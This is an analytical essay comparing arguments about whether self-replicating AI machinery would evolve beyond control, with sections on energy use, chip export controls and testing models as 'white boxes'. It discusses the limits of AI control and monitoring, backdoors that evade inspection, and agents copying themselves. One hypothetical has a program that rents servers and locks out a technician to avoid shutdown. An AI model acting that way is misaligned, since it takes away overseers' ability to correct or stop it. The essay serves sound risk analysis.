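A reader of *The convergent dynamic we missed*, a shorter version of Ellen's essay, objected that an AI could make its software almost immune to selection. Many copies could keep comparing their entire software, using checksums and other tools, and shut down any copy that differed. Selection would then have hardly any variants to work on.

Simple arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose three copies hold the same file, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption every hour. The copies compare files each hour and restore any that differs from the majority. The majority can be wrong only if at least two copies are corrupted in the same hour. The chance of that is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion, which works out to once in 38 million years. With five copies, at least three would have to be corrupted in the same hour, which would happen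 about once in 11 trillion years. These figures assume that the failures are independent, so a fault in the checking program that all the copies use would make them invalid.

Ellen accepts that engineers can correct flipped bits very reliably, but argues that they can't correct more complicated errors as reliably. Learning changes a machine's files by design, so a useful lesson and a dangerous one both change the checksum. To tell them apart, the machine must predict what the new code will do, and an error in behaviour is much harder to define than an error in a bit.

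Ellen's best evidence comes from backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and can later trigger with a particular input. Ellen cites research in which an attacker who controls the supposedly random numbers at the start of training can plant a backdoor that an inspector has no practical way of finding, even with full access to the model. This shows that inspection has limits. But an intelligent attacker designed that backdoor to be undetectable, and chance variation and selection might not produce anything as well hidden.

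Checking also takes time. In the discussion of *The Control Problem*, Ellen argues that an AI can't pause all its code during an inspection, because the inspecting program is part of the same machinery. New code may have to run before anyone can know its effects, and a small effect may grow before it can be corrected. Checks may even make things worse by removing only the harmful variants they can detect, which leaves the rest to spread.

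If a variant has a 1% advantage, like the cooling units, inspectors can cancel it by finding and removing 1% of the variant's copies in every generation, since 1.01 × 0.99 is slightly less than 1. They don't have to catch every copy to stop a variant they can recognise, but one they can't recognise at all keeps growing however many other variants they remove. A variant that is making the air unbreathable, though, has effects that anyone can measure. To cause extinction, it would have to stay unnoticed until the damage could no longer be stopped. Ellen's argument holds only if this happens sooner or later, whatever the inspectors do.

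A machine could also keep its goals and checking software fixed and let only the rest learn. *Designing for perpetual control* raises, but does not answer, the question of whether a stable core would be enough to prevent dangerous changes elsewhere in the machine.

### Design, self-restraint and other ways out

The reader who proposed the checks also argued that deliberate design is much faster than selection, since people developed the camera in decades while eyes took millions of years to evolve. Ellen replied that design is faster but less thorough. An eye cleans itself and heals small wounds because selection acted on everything that affected the animal's survival, whereas a camera's designers worked on the features they had thought of.

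Whether planning defeats selection depends on how quickly the target varies and how easy it is to find, and medicine has examples of both outcomes. Smallpox was under constant selection to spread, but people eradicated it in the 1970s with a vaccine and a worldwide search for cases. It helped that the virus infected only humans and changed slowly. Bacteria became resistant to penicillin within a few years of its widespread use, and doctors have been trying to keep up ever since. Ellen needs to explain why self-sufficient machinery must always be like the bacteria.

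Another reader asked why there are still cows in India. For many generations most Hindus have chosen not to eat them, so a society can apparently forgo a material advantage. Ellen answered that a few thousand years is a short time in evolution, that people get milk from cows, and that cows and people need nearly the same environment. Ellen added that restraint among machines would have to be almost universal. Suppose there are 10,000 groups of machines, and each is 99.99% likely to leave the biosphere alone for a century. The chance that all of them do is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

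This calculation treats each group as if it were alone. Human societies don't rely on every member behaving well, because other people can stop a thief. A society of machines could likewise restrain the groups that broke its rules, unless those groups were too well hidden or too strong. To answer this objection, Ellen relies on the sixth premise, that no system can monitor enough of what its parts are doing.

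A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control* pointed out that humanity also keeps learning and changing, so the same logic would apply to people. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary of the theory edited with Ellen's help, suggests that people differ from machines because they suffer when they ruin their environment, and the memory of local collapses encourages them to be more careful. Machines that didn't need the biosphere would have no such reason to protect it. This is a good argument that self-sufficient machines would be more dangerous to life than people are, but it doesn't rule out other reasons for them to protect the biosphere.

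Readers have also suggested that a well-meaning AI could accept the theory and respond by shutting itself down or moving its factories to uninhabited planets. The replies were that by then it might no longer control its parts, and that a shutdown would favour whichever parts were hardest to shut down. One reader asked about bioengineered creatures doing the work of AI. The reply was that substrate-needs convergence would then apply only to a limited extent or not at all, unless the creatures uploaded their minds to machines. So the argument depends on standardised hardware, and it would mostly not apply to a very intelligent being with a different kind of body.

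### The claim of impossibility

Critics could grant most of the first five premises, at least for machinery that makes its own parts. The conclusion depends mainly on the sixth and seventh. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* divides the argument into nine steps, including the claim that the control an AI would need to preserve its values is always greater than the control any system could have. Ellen and several readers agreed that this step is the crux. The essay leaves its proof out as beyond its scope, and aims only to show that the theory is plausible. When a reader asked where the proof was, the reply was an appeal for patience and a question about whether readers would recognise an unfamiliar proof if they saw one.

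Ellen is right that the machinery could never track everything its parts do. With 20 parts, there are 190 pairs that might affect each other and more than a million possible combinations. But a control system rarely has to track everything. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without following individual air molecules, because their movements average out. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* makes the same point about gases and contrasts them with three bodies orbiting one another, where a tiny measurement error grows until the prediction is useless. It suggests that an AI could not control its own effects if the world is more like the three bodies.

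Yet people can sometimes control a system even when they can't predict its behavior far ahead. The James Webb Space Telescope orbits a point where the pulls of the Sun and the Earth make its path unstable, so it would drift away if left alone. Its operators keep it there by measuring its position and firing its thrusters briefly every few weeks. They can do this because they know which quantities to measure and can correct errors faster than the errors grow. With machinery that kept redesigning itself, people might be unable to do either. That would depend on the machinery, and the argument has to rule out control for every possible design.

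Another gap is the step from "control is never perfect" to "failure is certain in the end". If the chance of disaster were 1% in every century, the chance of escaping it for n centuries would be 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. But if the chance were 1% in the first century and halved in each later one, the total could never exceed 2%, however long the machinery ran. Ellen's conclusion depends on the risk not falling this quickly. According to a reply in the same discussion, engineers usually learn more about a system over time, but a system that keeps learning keeps producing new unknowns. These unknowns might keep the risk high, but nobody has shown that they must.

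The same reply uses Boeing to show how small mistakes combine. After two crashes of its 737 Max, the company had strong reasons to tighten its controls, yet a panel still blew out of one of its aircraft in flight. This is good evidence that careful organisations miss things, but not of a trend towards total failure, since most of the other aircraft kept flying and engineers could inspect them. The comparison is still worrying because people could not learn from an extinction and try again.

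The seventh premise has gaps too. Ellen's example is that manufacturers melt silicon at over 1,400 °C, while a human body needs something near room temperature. But the heat can be kept inside a furnace. Ellen admits that people can measure temperature and control it locally, but says that machines would need innumerable other conditions that people could not control. The essay leaves most of these unspecified. Oxygen and moisture corrode metal, for instance, so machines might last longer in air that people could not breathe. But sealing the machines in would also solve that problem, and would probably be cheaper than changing the atmosphere. A critic of *The Control Problem* asked where the promised logical necessity was, and noted that the machines would have the rest of the solar system to work with. The critic still valued the idea that machines' physical needs may be a better guide to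 their long-run behaviour than their early goals.

In *Designing for perpetual control*, Ellen says other researchers would have to verify the result before it could justify moving money from control research to stopping AI development. For now, the argument gives a reason to think that self-sufficient machinery could slowly become lethal even if its makers gave it good goals. Ellen also makes a weaker claim, that nobody could guarantee that the risk of extinction would stay below an acceptable level. This claim is much easier to believe than certain extinction, and Ellen thinks it would be reason enough not to build such machinery.

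### Millidge's populations of models

Like Ellen, Beren Millidge, a researcher in AI and neuroscience, fears that AI systems will evolve, but his argument needs fewer assumptions. In *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, a 2023 essay he describes as speculative, he expects many AI systems to compete without any single one taking over. Companies would use large numbers of AI agents, systems that pursue tasks on their own, and these agents would do business with each other under less and less human supervision. Once the agents could copy and modify themselves, they would evolve, and the best replicators would multiply until they had used up the available computing power.

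Millidge compares these populations to bacteria. Most animals get their genes only from their parents, but a bacterium can also pick up a gene from an unrelated neighbour, which is one way that antibiotic resistance spreads so fast. AI systems could exchange code and weights similarly. Suppose one agent has a module that finds cheap computing power and another has a module that wins customers. If agents can exchange modules, a single agent can have both within hours, whereas if they could only inherit them, one line would have to develop the other's skill for itself.

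His evidence comes from people who make pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image model. On a website called CivitAI, they share small files of weight changes, each of which gives the model a certain style or subject. A user can mix them:

new weights = original weights + 0.7 × (changes for watercolour) + 0.3 × (changes for night scenes)

Millidge says that such mixtures mostly work as expected, though modules for more complicated skills may not combine as well. People choose what to mix on CivitAI, so the process is closer to dog breeding than to the evolution of bacteria in the wild. Millidge also notes that modules might give people more control over AI systems as well as make the systems better at evolving.

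He thinks humans would lose an evolutionary contest because they use more energy and take decades to grow up. The point about growing up is sound, but the one about energy is doubtful. Ellen writes that brains process information with much less energy than current chips.

Unlike Ellen, Millidge doesn't think the outcome is inevitable. Evolution needs variation, selection and differences in how fast things reproduce, so people could prevent it by removing any one of these. He argues that humanity can keep control only through a "monopoly on agency", just as a state survives by keeping a monopoly on force. People could use very capable models that answer questions, but only people, and agents under their close control, would pursue goals of their own in the world. But a short program that keeps feeding a model's output back to it as the next input may be enough to turn it into an agent. Companies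 now sell AI agents widely, so any monopoly would have to rest on close control of them.

Millidge considers two ways to keep control. People could build one AI powerful enough to prevent the others from evolving, and hope that it had the right values, but he thinks competition makes this unlikely. Or people could merge with AI through brain–computer interfaces (BCIs), which would connect a brain directly to a model. He believes that brains and models represent ideas in similar ways, so fairly simple software could translate between them. He sees the limited bandwidth for reading from and writing to the brain as the main obstacle. If he is right, people could download skills and act together more effectively against uncontrolled agents.

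Readers doubted that either the monopoly or the merger would work. One pointed out that if AI agents thought 20 to 100 times faster than people, a lapse of a couple of years anywhere in the world could give them a century of research. Another asked why connecting a person's brain to a computer would help them control AI better than a keyboard does, when the AI could use the same connection to manipulate them. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues that hybrids only move the conflict between artificial and biological needs inside one individual. Millidge himself accepts that enhanced people would compete with unenhanced ones, and he expects a constant struggle to keep wild agents from multiplying.

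The danger he describes could come much sooner than Ellen's, because agents could copy themselves across rented computers while people still made every chip. As long as people made the chips, they could respond by cutting off the supply of hardware and electricity, but this would not work against machinery that produced its own.

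## The case that living bodies keep important advantages

Every living cell makes its own replacement parts, which no machine yet does. Johannes Jaeger, who works on the philosophy of biology, thinks this ability separates agents, which act for themselves, from tools. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), he argues that organisms have goals of their own because they make themselves, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from outside. He concludes that a general AI beyond human control is extremely unlikely with anything like today's methods, and that people should worry about the harm narrow AI tools do now.

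### How a cell makes itself

Biologists call this self-manufacture autopoiesis. In Jaeger's example, a cell's chemistry turns food into proteins, fats and other large molecules. A new protein is a long chain that folds into the right shape only if the fluid around it has the right composition. Pumps in the cell's outer membrane maintain that fluid by letting nutrients in and pushing waste out. The pumps are themselves folded proteins, and the cell builds the membrane from its own fats. The cell needs food from outside, but it makes all these parts itself, and each part helps to produce the others.

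Suppose a cell has 1,000 pumps of one kind and 5% of them break down every hour. The number stays level if the cell makes 50 new ones an hour:

steady number = number made per hour ÷ fraction lost per hour = 50 ÷ 0.05 = 1,000

Suppose a cell has 1,000 pumps that take in food, and each hour it loses 5% of them and makes 50 new ones. If an injury destroys half the pumps, the cell at first loses only 25 an hour while still making 50, so the number climbs back towards 1,000 without anyone repairing it. If production stops, half the pumps are gone within about 14 hours, and the cell takes in less food and makes less of everything else. A data centre that loses 5% of its servers every year takes about 14 years to lose half, but nothing inside it makes servers, so the number recovers only if someone delivers more.

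Jaeger argues that living things have goals because they must keep making themselves. A cell that stopped doing this would fall apart, so its first goal, which nobody gave it, is to stay alive. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium needs it to survive. Losing a game does not harm a chess program, and its owner can store it, delete it and load it again without affecting how well it plays.

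Jaeger also thinks that organisms have no separate software. A computer program doesn't build the processor that runs it, but a cell's DNA encodes the enzymes that read it, and those enzymes work only after they have folded in the fluid that the whole cell maintains. An organism must also decide which of the countless things around it are relevant to its survival, whereas he says an algorithm gets a problem that someone has already defined. Of the seven abilities he includes in general intelligence, he thinks only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning can be turned into formal procedures. The other four are common sense, setting one's own goals, coping with ambiguity and finding new ways to represent what one knows.

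A disadvantage of self-manufacture is that a body can't pause it, whereas a server can sit unplugged for a year and then start again. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that when the heart stops, a person loses consciousness within about 15 seconds and brain cells start to die after four to seven minutes.

### Whether goals from outside are safer

Jaeger is right that no algorithm manufactures its own hardware, but a system whose goals come from outside may still escape control. A heat-seeking missile has no goals of its own, yet it is still dangerous to the pilot it is chasing. Even without any wish to survive, a program instructed to keep a website online might rent extra servers and lock out a technician who was about to switch one off, because the shutdown would interrupt the website.

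The difference between goals that come from inside a system and goals set from outside is also less clear than it looks. People didn't choose to feel hunger or fear; evolution gave them those feelings. Jaeger could answer that evolution isn't an agent with purposes, and that an animal's hunger serves the animal, while a program's target serves its owner. This is a good reason to deny that the program is an agent in the biological sense, but it helps much less in predicting what the program will do.

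Jaeger's prediction that algorithms would keep relying on people to mediate their effects on the world looks less accurate now. Companies let AI agents send messages, change files and buy things without a person approving each step. Chatbots also handle vague requests that nobody has defined in advance, such as making a letter friendlier. Jaeger would call this mimicry of understanding, and he may be right, but a system that can do the job affects other people in much the same way whether or not it understands.

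### Twenty watts against a thousand

Bodies have a more measurable advantage in energy use. An adult brain needs about 400 kilocalories a day, or roughly 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. AI accelerator chips draw far more. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) studied servers with eight Nvidia H100 accelerators each. During demanding training, a server drew on average no more than 76% of its 10.2-kilowatt rating, or about 7,750 watts, as much as almost 390 brains. An idle H100 still draws 72.5 watts, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026).

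For newer chips, design figures are easier to find than measurements of whole servers. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) takes the design power of a rack of 72 accelerators, subtracts the power of the switches that connect them and divides by 72. The result includes each chip's share of the power for the other equipment in the rack.

| Accelerator, with its share of the server or rack | Power | Kind of figure | Number of 20-watt brains |
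|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 970 W | measured during demanding training | 48 |
| B200 | 1,454 W | design power | 73 |
| B300 | 1,663 W | design power | 83 |
| Rubin | 2,631 W | estimate of design power | 132 |

But watts only measure how fast something uses energy, so comparing efficiency also requires knowing how long a task takes and how many tasks are running at once. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a model with 32 billion weights on a single B200. An average chat reply took 95 joules, which a brain uses in about five seconds. A difficult science question, for which the model wrote out its reasoning, took 2,192 joules, which a brain uses in almost two minutes.

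The average chat reply was 627 tokens, or roughly 470 words. Someone typing 40 words a minute would need about 12 minutes to write it, and their brain would use about 14,000 joules in that time, nearly 150 times as much as the chip. The chip uses so little energy per reply because it can work on as many as 512 conversations at once.

Both figures leave out some of the energy used. Accelerators account for only 50–70% of a data centre's energy, so a reply probably uses between 135 and 190 joules in total. The brain needs a body to work, and it uses only about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. Counting the whole data centre and the whole body increases the machine's energy advantage.

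Neither figure includes the energy used for learning. A human brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in twenty years. If a developer trained a model on 10,000 B200s for 90 days at their design power, the training would use about 31 million kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as 9,000 brains use in twenty years. But the developer can copy the trained model, so if it had ten million users, the training would come to about three kilowatt-hours per user.

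The tasks differ too, because while the typist writes, the same brain keeps them upright, listens for the doorbell and forms memories they may use next week. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* notes that only a fraction of the power used by the cortex, the brain's outer layer, goes to computation. The brain's advantage is probably clearest in a task like carrying a tray across a crowded kitchen. A robot doing this needs its own battery or a fast connection to a distant computer, and it has only one body to control, so it can't spread its energy use over 512 customers in the same way.

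### What exact copying costs in energy

The exactness that lets a program run on any chip takes energy, because every circuit must push its voltage to a clear 0 or 1 even when a rough answer would do. General-purpose chips also use energy to fetch a model's weights from memory whenever they are needed. According to figures in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers may take 20 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule), while fetching them from memory can take about 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much.

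At that rate, reading 32 billion 16-bit weights once would take about 10 joules. If 512 conversations share that read, the energy used falls to 0.02 joules per conversation. This is one reason a chip serving many users at once is so much more efficient than one serving a single user.

A brain stores the strength of each connection at the connection itself, so it doesn't have to fetch that information from elsewhere. Hinton's low-power mortal computers would work similarly. According to a press report quoted by New Savanna (2022), he suggested in a 2022 talk that people might "grow" these computers without expensive chip factories.

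Engineers have built analogue chips that calculate inside their memory, though they still make them in factories. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes one from IBM and Micron that stores each weight as the conductance of flash-memory cells. The chip applies voltages that represent the inputs, so each cell's current is an input times a weight. The currents add up in a shared wire to give w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and a converter turns the total into a digital number.

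The analogue chip performed up to 4.2 trillion operations per second per watt. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) lists a rack of B300s at 360 million billion 16-bit operations per second, which is about 2.7 trillion per watt at the rack's design power of 135 kilowatts. The analogue chip's figure is about 1.6 times higher, but it covers only the chip's own computing circuits, and the chip's weights were about as precise as 3-bit numbers. The rack's figure covers a complete system at higher precision, but it is a peak rating that real programs rarely reach. Narayanan and colleagues also list a fully digital chip that calculates inside its memory at almost 63 trillion operations per second per watt, not counting the energy for reloading its weights. So these numbers don't show that analogue hardware is more efficient.

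*SMART-AIMC* (2026) reports that analogue addition is about ten times as efficient as digital addition, but that the converters between analogue and digital signals use most of the energy. If addition falls from 10 units of energy to 1 and conversion adds 6, the total is 7, and the saving is only 30%. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) explains that analogue chips help most when a model is processing a long prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. They help less when it is writing a reply, because moving data then takes more of the energy.

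IBM and Micron's chip is a poor test of Hinton's idea because it isn't mortal. Someone could write its weights into a second chip and get nearly the same behaviour. The researchers trained an image-recognition network in software, then wrote its weights into the chip's cells, setting each to one of 16 levels. On pictures in ten categories, the chip was 95.96% accurate, against 96.39% for the original software. With a hundred categories, the gap grew to about three percentage points.

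In *Hinton*, a forum discussion of mortal hardware, one commenter argued that hardware can get the energy savings by computing inside memory, without being impossible to copy. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that learning on the device is harder than running a finished model on it, because small errors and drifting components disturb the weight updates. *Mortal Computation* (2023) proposes a research programme for machines that would also maintain themselves, but leaves open how to measure their efficiency.

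### What a replacement chip depends on

Both analogue and digital chips come from a long chain of factories. One company purifies silicon, grows it into a single large crystal and slices it into wafers. A chip factory coats each wafer with a light-sensitive layer, and a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto it. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer or deposit new material, and the factory repeats the cycle dozens of times. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Separate factories make the memory, and a packaging plant joins it to the processor through thousands of tiny connections. The finished chip still needs a circuit board, cooling and a steady supply of electricity.

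The IBM and Micron prototype needed much of this chain. Its researchers worked in the United States, Switzerland, Greece and Japan. They took a processor wafer from a conventional chip factory and a custom memory wafer, and added copper patches a few thousandths of a millimetre across to both. They then cut out processors, bonded them onto the memory so that the patches met, tested the results and discarded the faulty ones. A cell, by contrast, makes its own parts from sugar, salts and other small molecules in a space a few hundredths of a millimetre wide.

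People depend on supply chains too, and many would starve if the world's industry stopped. But crops and animals reproduce without factories, so some people would survive and have children. Data centres would shut down once their power and backup fuel ran out.

### Cheap electricity and automated factories

Hinton accepts that brains use less energy, but doesn't think this will keep them from being overtaken. According to the notes on his 2025 Toronto lecture in justunsix's *Frontiers of AI*, he concluded that digital computation is preferable if energy is available, because digital models can share what they learn. Another commenter in the forum discussion doubted that mortal computers would have many uses unless they were several orders of magnitude cheaper, since their owners couldn't copy a trained model.

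Electricity prices support this reply. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys enough electricity for about 190,000 of the 95-joule chat responses. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that all the accelerators in a large series of model tests used 1.34 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $268 at that price. Running a B200 at its design power for an eight-hour day costs about $2.30, far less than most people earn in a day.

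The supply of electricity is a more serious limit than its price. Chung and colleagues point out that new power sources take years to plan and build, and that many data centres already can't get as much power as they want. Better chips help operators do more computing with the power they have. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), a cluster of newer accelerators did 1.9 times the work of an H100 cluster on the same power budget, with fewer chips.

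AI's dependence on human industry may also shrink. Jaeger thinks an algorithm that made its own hardware would need a new kind of computer architecture, an end to the strict separation of hardware and software, and much more flexible materials. A machine that builds itself as a cell does may need all of these, but a program that used robots to run ordinary mines and chip factories wouldn't need any of them. This system would be clumsier than a cell, but it could still replace its parts, which is all that Ellen's argument requires.

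Even if machines did 99 of the 100 jobs needed to make a chip, the people doing the last one could still stop production. But they might not, because they would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to act even though hospitals, banks and power grids relied on the same chips.

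## The case that the same features make AI easier to control

AI's dependence on a few chip factories gives governments a practical way to limit it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that officials can find, count and withhold AI chips much more easily than they can control data, ideas or finished models. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers can inspect, test and alter a model in ways that nobody can use on a person. If these arguments are right, the standard parts that Ellen fears and the exact copying that Hinton fears also help people stay in control.

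### Why chips are easier to govern than people

A developer needs chips, data, algorithms and skilled people to make a trained model. Sastry and colleagues use their own judgement, rather than measurements, to rate these inputs and the finished model on four properties that make something easier to govern.

| | Chips | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
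| Detectability | high | low | low | medium | low |
| Excludability | high | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Quantifiability | high | medium | medium | low | low |
| Concentration of supply | high | low | medium | medium | high |

Detectability is how easily an outsider can find the thing. Suppose a company installs 20,000 H100 accelerators in servers of eight, each server with a rating of 10.2 kilowatts. The power they need is

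20,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 kW = 25,500 kW

This is about as much electricity as 20,000 American homes use, and cooling the chips adds to it. The company needs permits, a large connection to the power grid and a building that shows up in satellite images, but it might hide the chips underground or inside another factory. An inspector who finds a data centre still has to learn which programs it runs, and most data centres run many that have nothing to do with AI.

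Chips are excludable, which means their owner can keep other people from using them. The owner can shut out a customer or a hacker by cutting the network connection. Nobody can do that with a published idea, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict RSA, a method of encryption, in the 1970s. Chips can still be smuggled. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips had secretly entered China in three months. But smugglers have to carry every chip across a border, while anyone with a model's file can copy it a million times.

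Quantifiability matters because an official can enforce a limit only by measuring what it applies to. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If 1,000 of them train a model for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% of their top speed, they perform

1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about ten times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. So an official who knows how many chips a company has can estimate the largest training run it could have carried out, without seeing the model.

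Supply is concentrated because very few companies can do the hardest steps. Only ASML makes the finest lithography machines. Sastry and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC did about 90% of the contract manufacturing of the most advanced chips in 2020. Nvidia designed over 90% of the accelerators in data centres. A government that wants to restrict chips has to deal with only a handful of companies, and a newcomer would need many years to replace any of them. Ellen's argument starts from the fact that manufacturers can make chips to one standard, but the precise equipment this requires also limits production to a few companies for now.

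Skilled people have these properties to some degree. Governments can find many AI researchers through their publications and employers, and can refuse them visas. But a free country can't order a researcher to stop thinking about a problem, and its laws protect privacy and freedom of association. Talent is also very hard to measure. The researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had about as much data and computing power as others before them, so nobody could have predicted the invention by counting staff. Citation counts don't solve this, because they favour older researchers and vary between fields.

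Sastry and colleagues want governments to regulate the training of powerful models as well as their use. A single copy of a finished model runs on so few chips that officials would struggle to find it, particularly if someone had stolen or published the weights. Training usually takes thousands of chips in one place, although developers might evade detection by spreading it over many sites.

### Hardware rules at the end of 2026

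The United States can regulate chips outside its borders because almost all advanced chips depend on American technology. Exporters need a licence to send them to China or to any company with its headquarters there. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, relaxed its policy on chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. It now considers applications to export these chips to China case by case instead of normally refusing them, according to the Federal Register (2026). The exporter must show that it will ship no more than half as many of these chips to China and Macau as to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment, and the application must list remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

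For a long time, a Chinese company could rent the use of chips in another country instead of importing them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security had even advised that its regulations did not cover this service. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed that position and took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data centre starts to supply such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner needs a licence too. The licence requirement does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

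National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it counts for about 990 × 16, or 15,840. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so a provider can't stay under the limit by splitting 1,000 H100s between two connected buildings.

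The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission if they use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model. The 1,000 H100s above would take almost ten months to perform that many operations.

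While the United States extended its control over chips, the November rule rescinded a Biden administration regulation that the government had never enforced. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this removed the export control on model weights. American export law therefore focuses on chips, which people can count but not copy.

As of early December, no American law requires location verification for exported chips. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its tracking software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It has given no start date (Voltgrid News, 2026, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*).

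One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A server at a known place sends the message, and the chip sends back an answer that proves its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer after 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up. According to Voltgrid News, location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is usually enough to identify the country. But the location doesn't show who is using the chip over the internet.

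Congress may soon turn some of this into law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence package. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced chips with location tracking or inventory monitoring. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking tools.

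The legal basis of the remote-access rule is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had previously asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it is not yet law.

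Sastry and colleagues also discuss much stronger measures, such as an international register of chips, hardware that limits how many chips can work together, and a requirement for several parties to approve a risky training run. No government has adopted these. The American rules aim to keep computing power from rival states, but they don't stop an American company from training a dangerous model at home. A government that wanted to prevent that would still need the same chip counts, customer checks and licences.

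### Better algorithms weaken limits on chips

As algorithms improve, a developer needs less computing to reach the same ability. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, the amount needed after t months would be

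computing needed = original amount × (½)^(t ÷ 8)

After two years, the computing power needed for the same work would fall to an eighth. A company with 750 H100s, just within the American threshold, could then do what takes 6,000 today. Faster chips would not help the company get around the limit, because the threshold counts each chip's speed. But better algorithms would, because as they improve, officials can infer less from the number of operations about what a model can do.

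Sastry and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress weakens hardware controls, and that some specialised models could be dangerous even though they need little computing. One of their proposals is to review periodically which technologies are controlled. But if officials kept lowering the computing threshold to match better algorithms, the controls would eventually apply to ordinary businesses and universities.

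A hardware limit that weakens can still be useful, though it is better at delaying the spread of a dangerous ability than at preventing it for good. In the example, the company with 750 chips gets the ability two years after the company with 6,000. During those two years, people could study the more powerful model, repair the software it might attack and decide what to allow. Companies with more chips also benefit from better algorithms, so the most capable models would probably still come from a few large developers that governments can identify.

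### A thousand copies from the same starting state

Belrose and Pope call an AI model a "white box" because its developers can see and change every number in it. An employer can reward, warn or train an employee, but can't see or change the brain connections behind a bad habit.

Suppose a bank wants a model to answer its customers but worries that the model might tell a caller someone else's balance. An engineer writes a conversation in which a caller pretends to be an account holder's husband. The engineer then loads the same weights, bank instructions and conversation into 1,000 instances. They start out identical, but they choose words partly at random, so their answers differ. If 12 of them reveal the balance, the best estimate of the leak rate is 1.2%, and the true rate probably lies between 0.7% and 2.1%.

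Even if none of the 1,000 copies reveals the information, the engineer can't conclude that the model never will. If the true leak rate is p, the chance that all 1,000 copies pass is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a clean result makes any higher rate unlikely but doesn't rule out a lower one. A bank that took 100,000 such calls a year might still have up to 300 leaks.

The engineer can also use the copies to find out what causes a leak. Suppose the engineer tells 500 copies, in one extra line, that the bank records its calls, and leaves that line out for the other 500. If 2 copies with the line reveal the balance and 15 without it do, the line probably made the difference, because everything else was the same and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred tests.

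Nobody can run this experiment on a human clerk, who would remember the first call when the second one came and, after a few more, would realise that something was odd. The bank could test 1,000 different clerks, but it would learn about clerks in general, not the one it wanted to hire. The model's 1,000 answers would also use only about half a cent's worth of electricity, based on the 95 joules per chat reply that Chung and colleagues measured on one chip.

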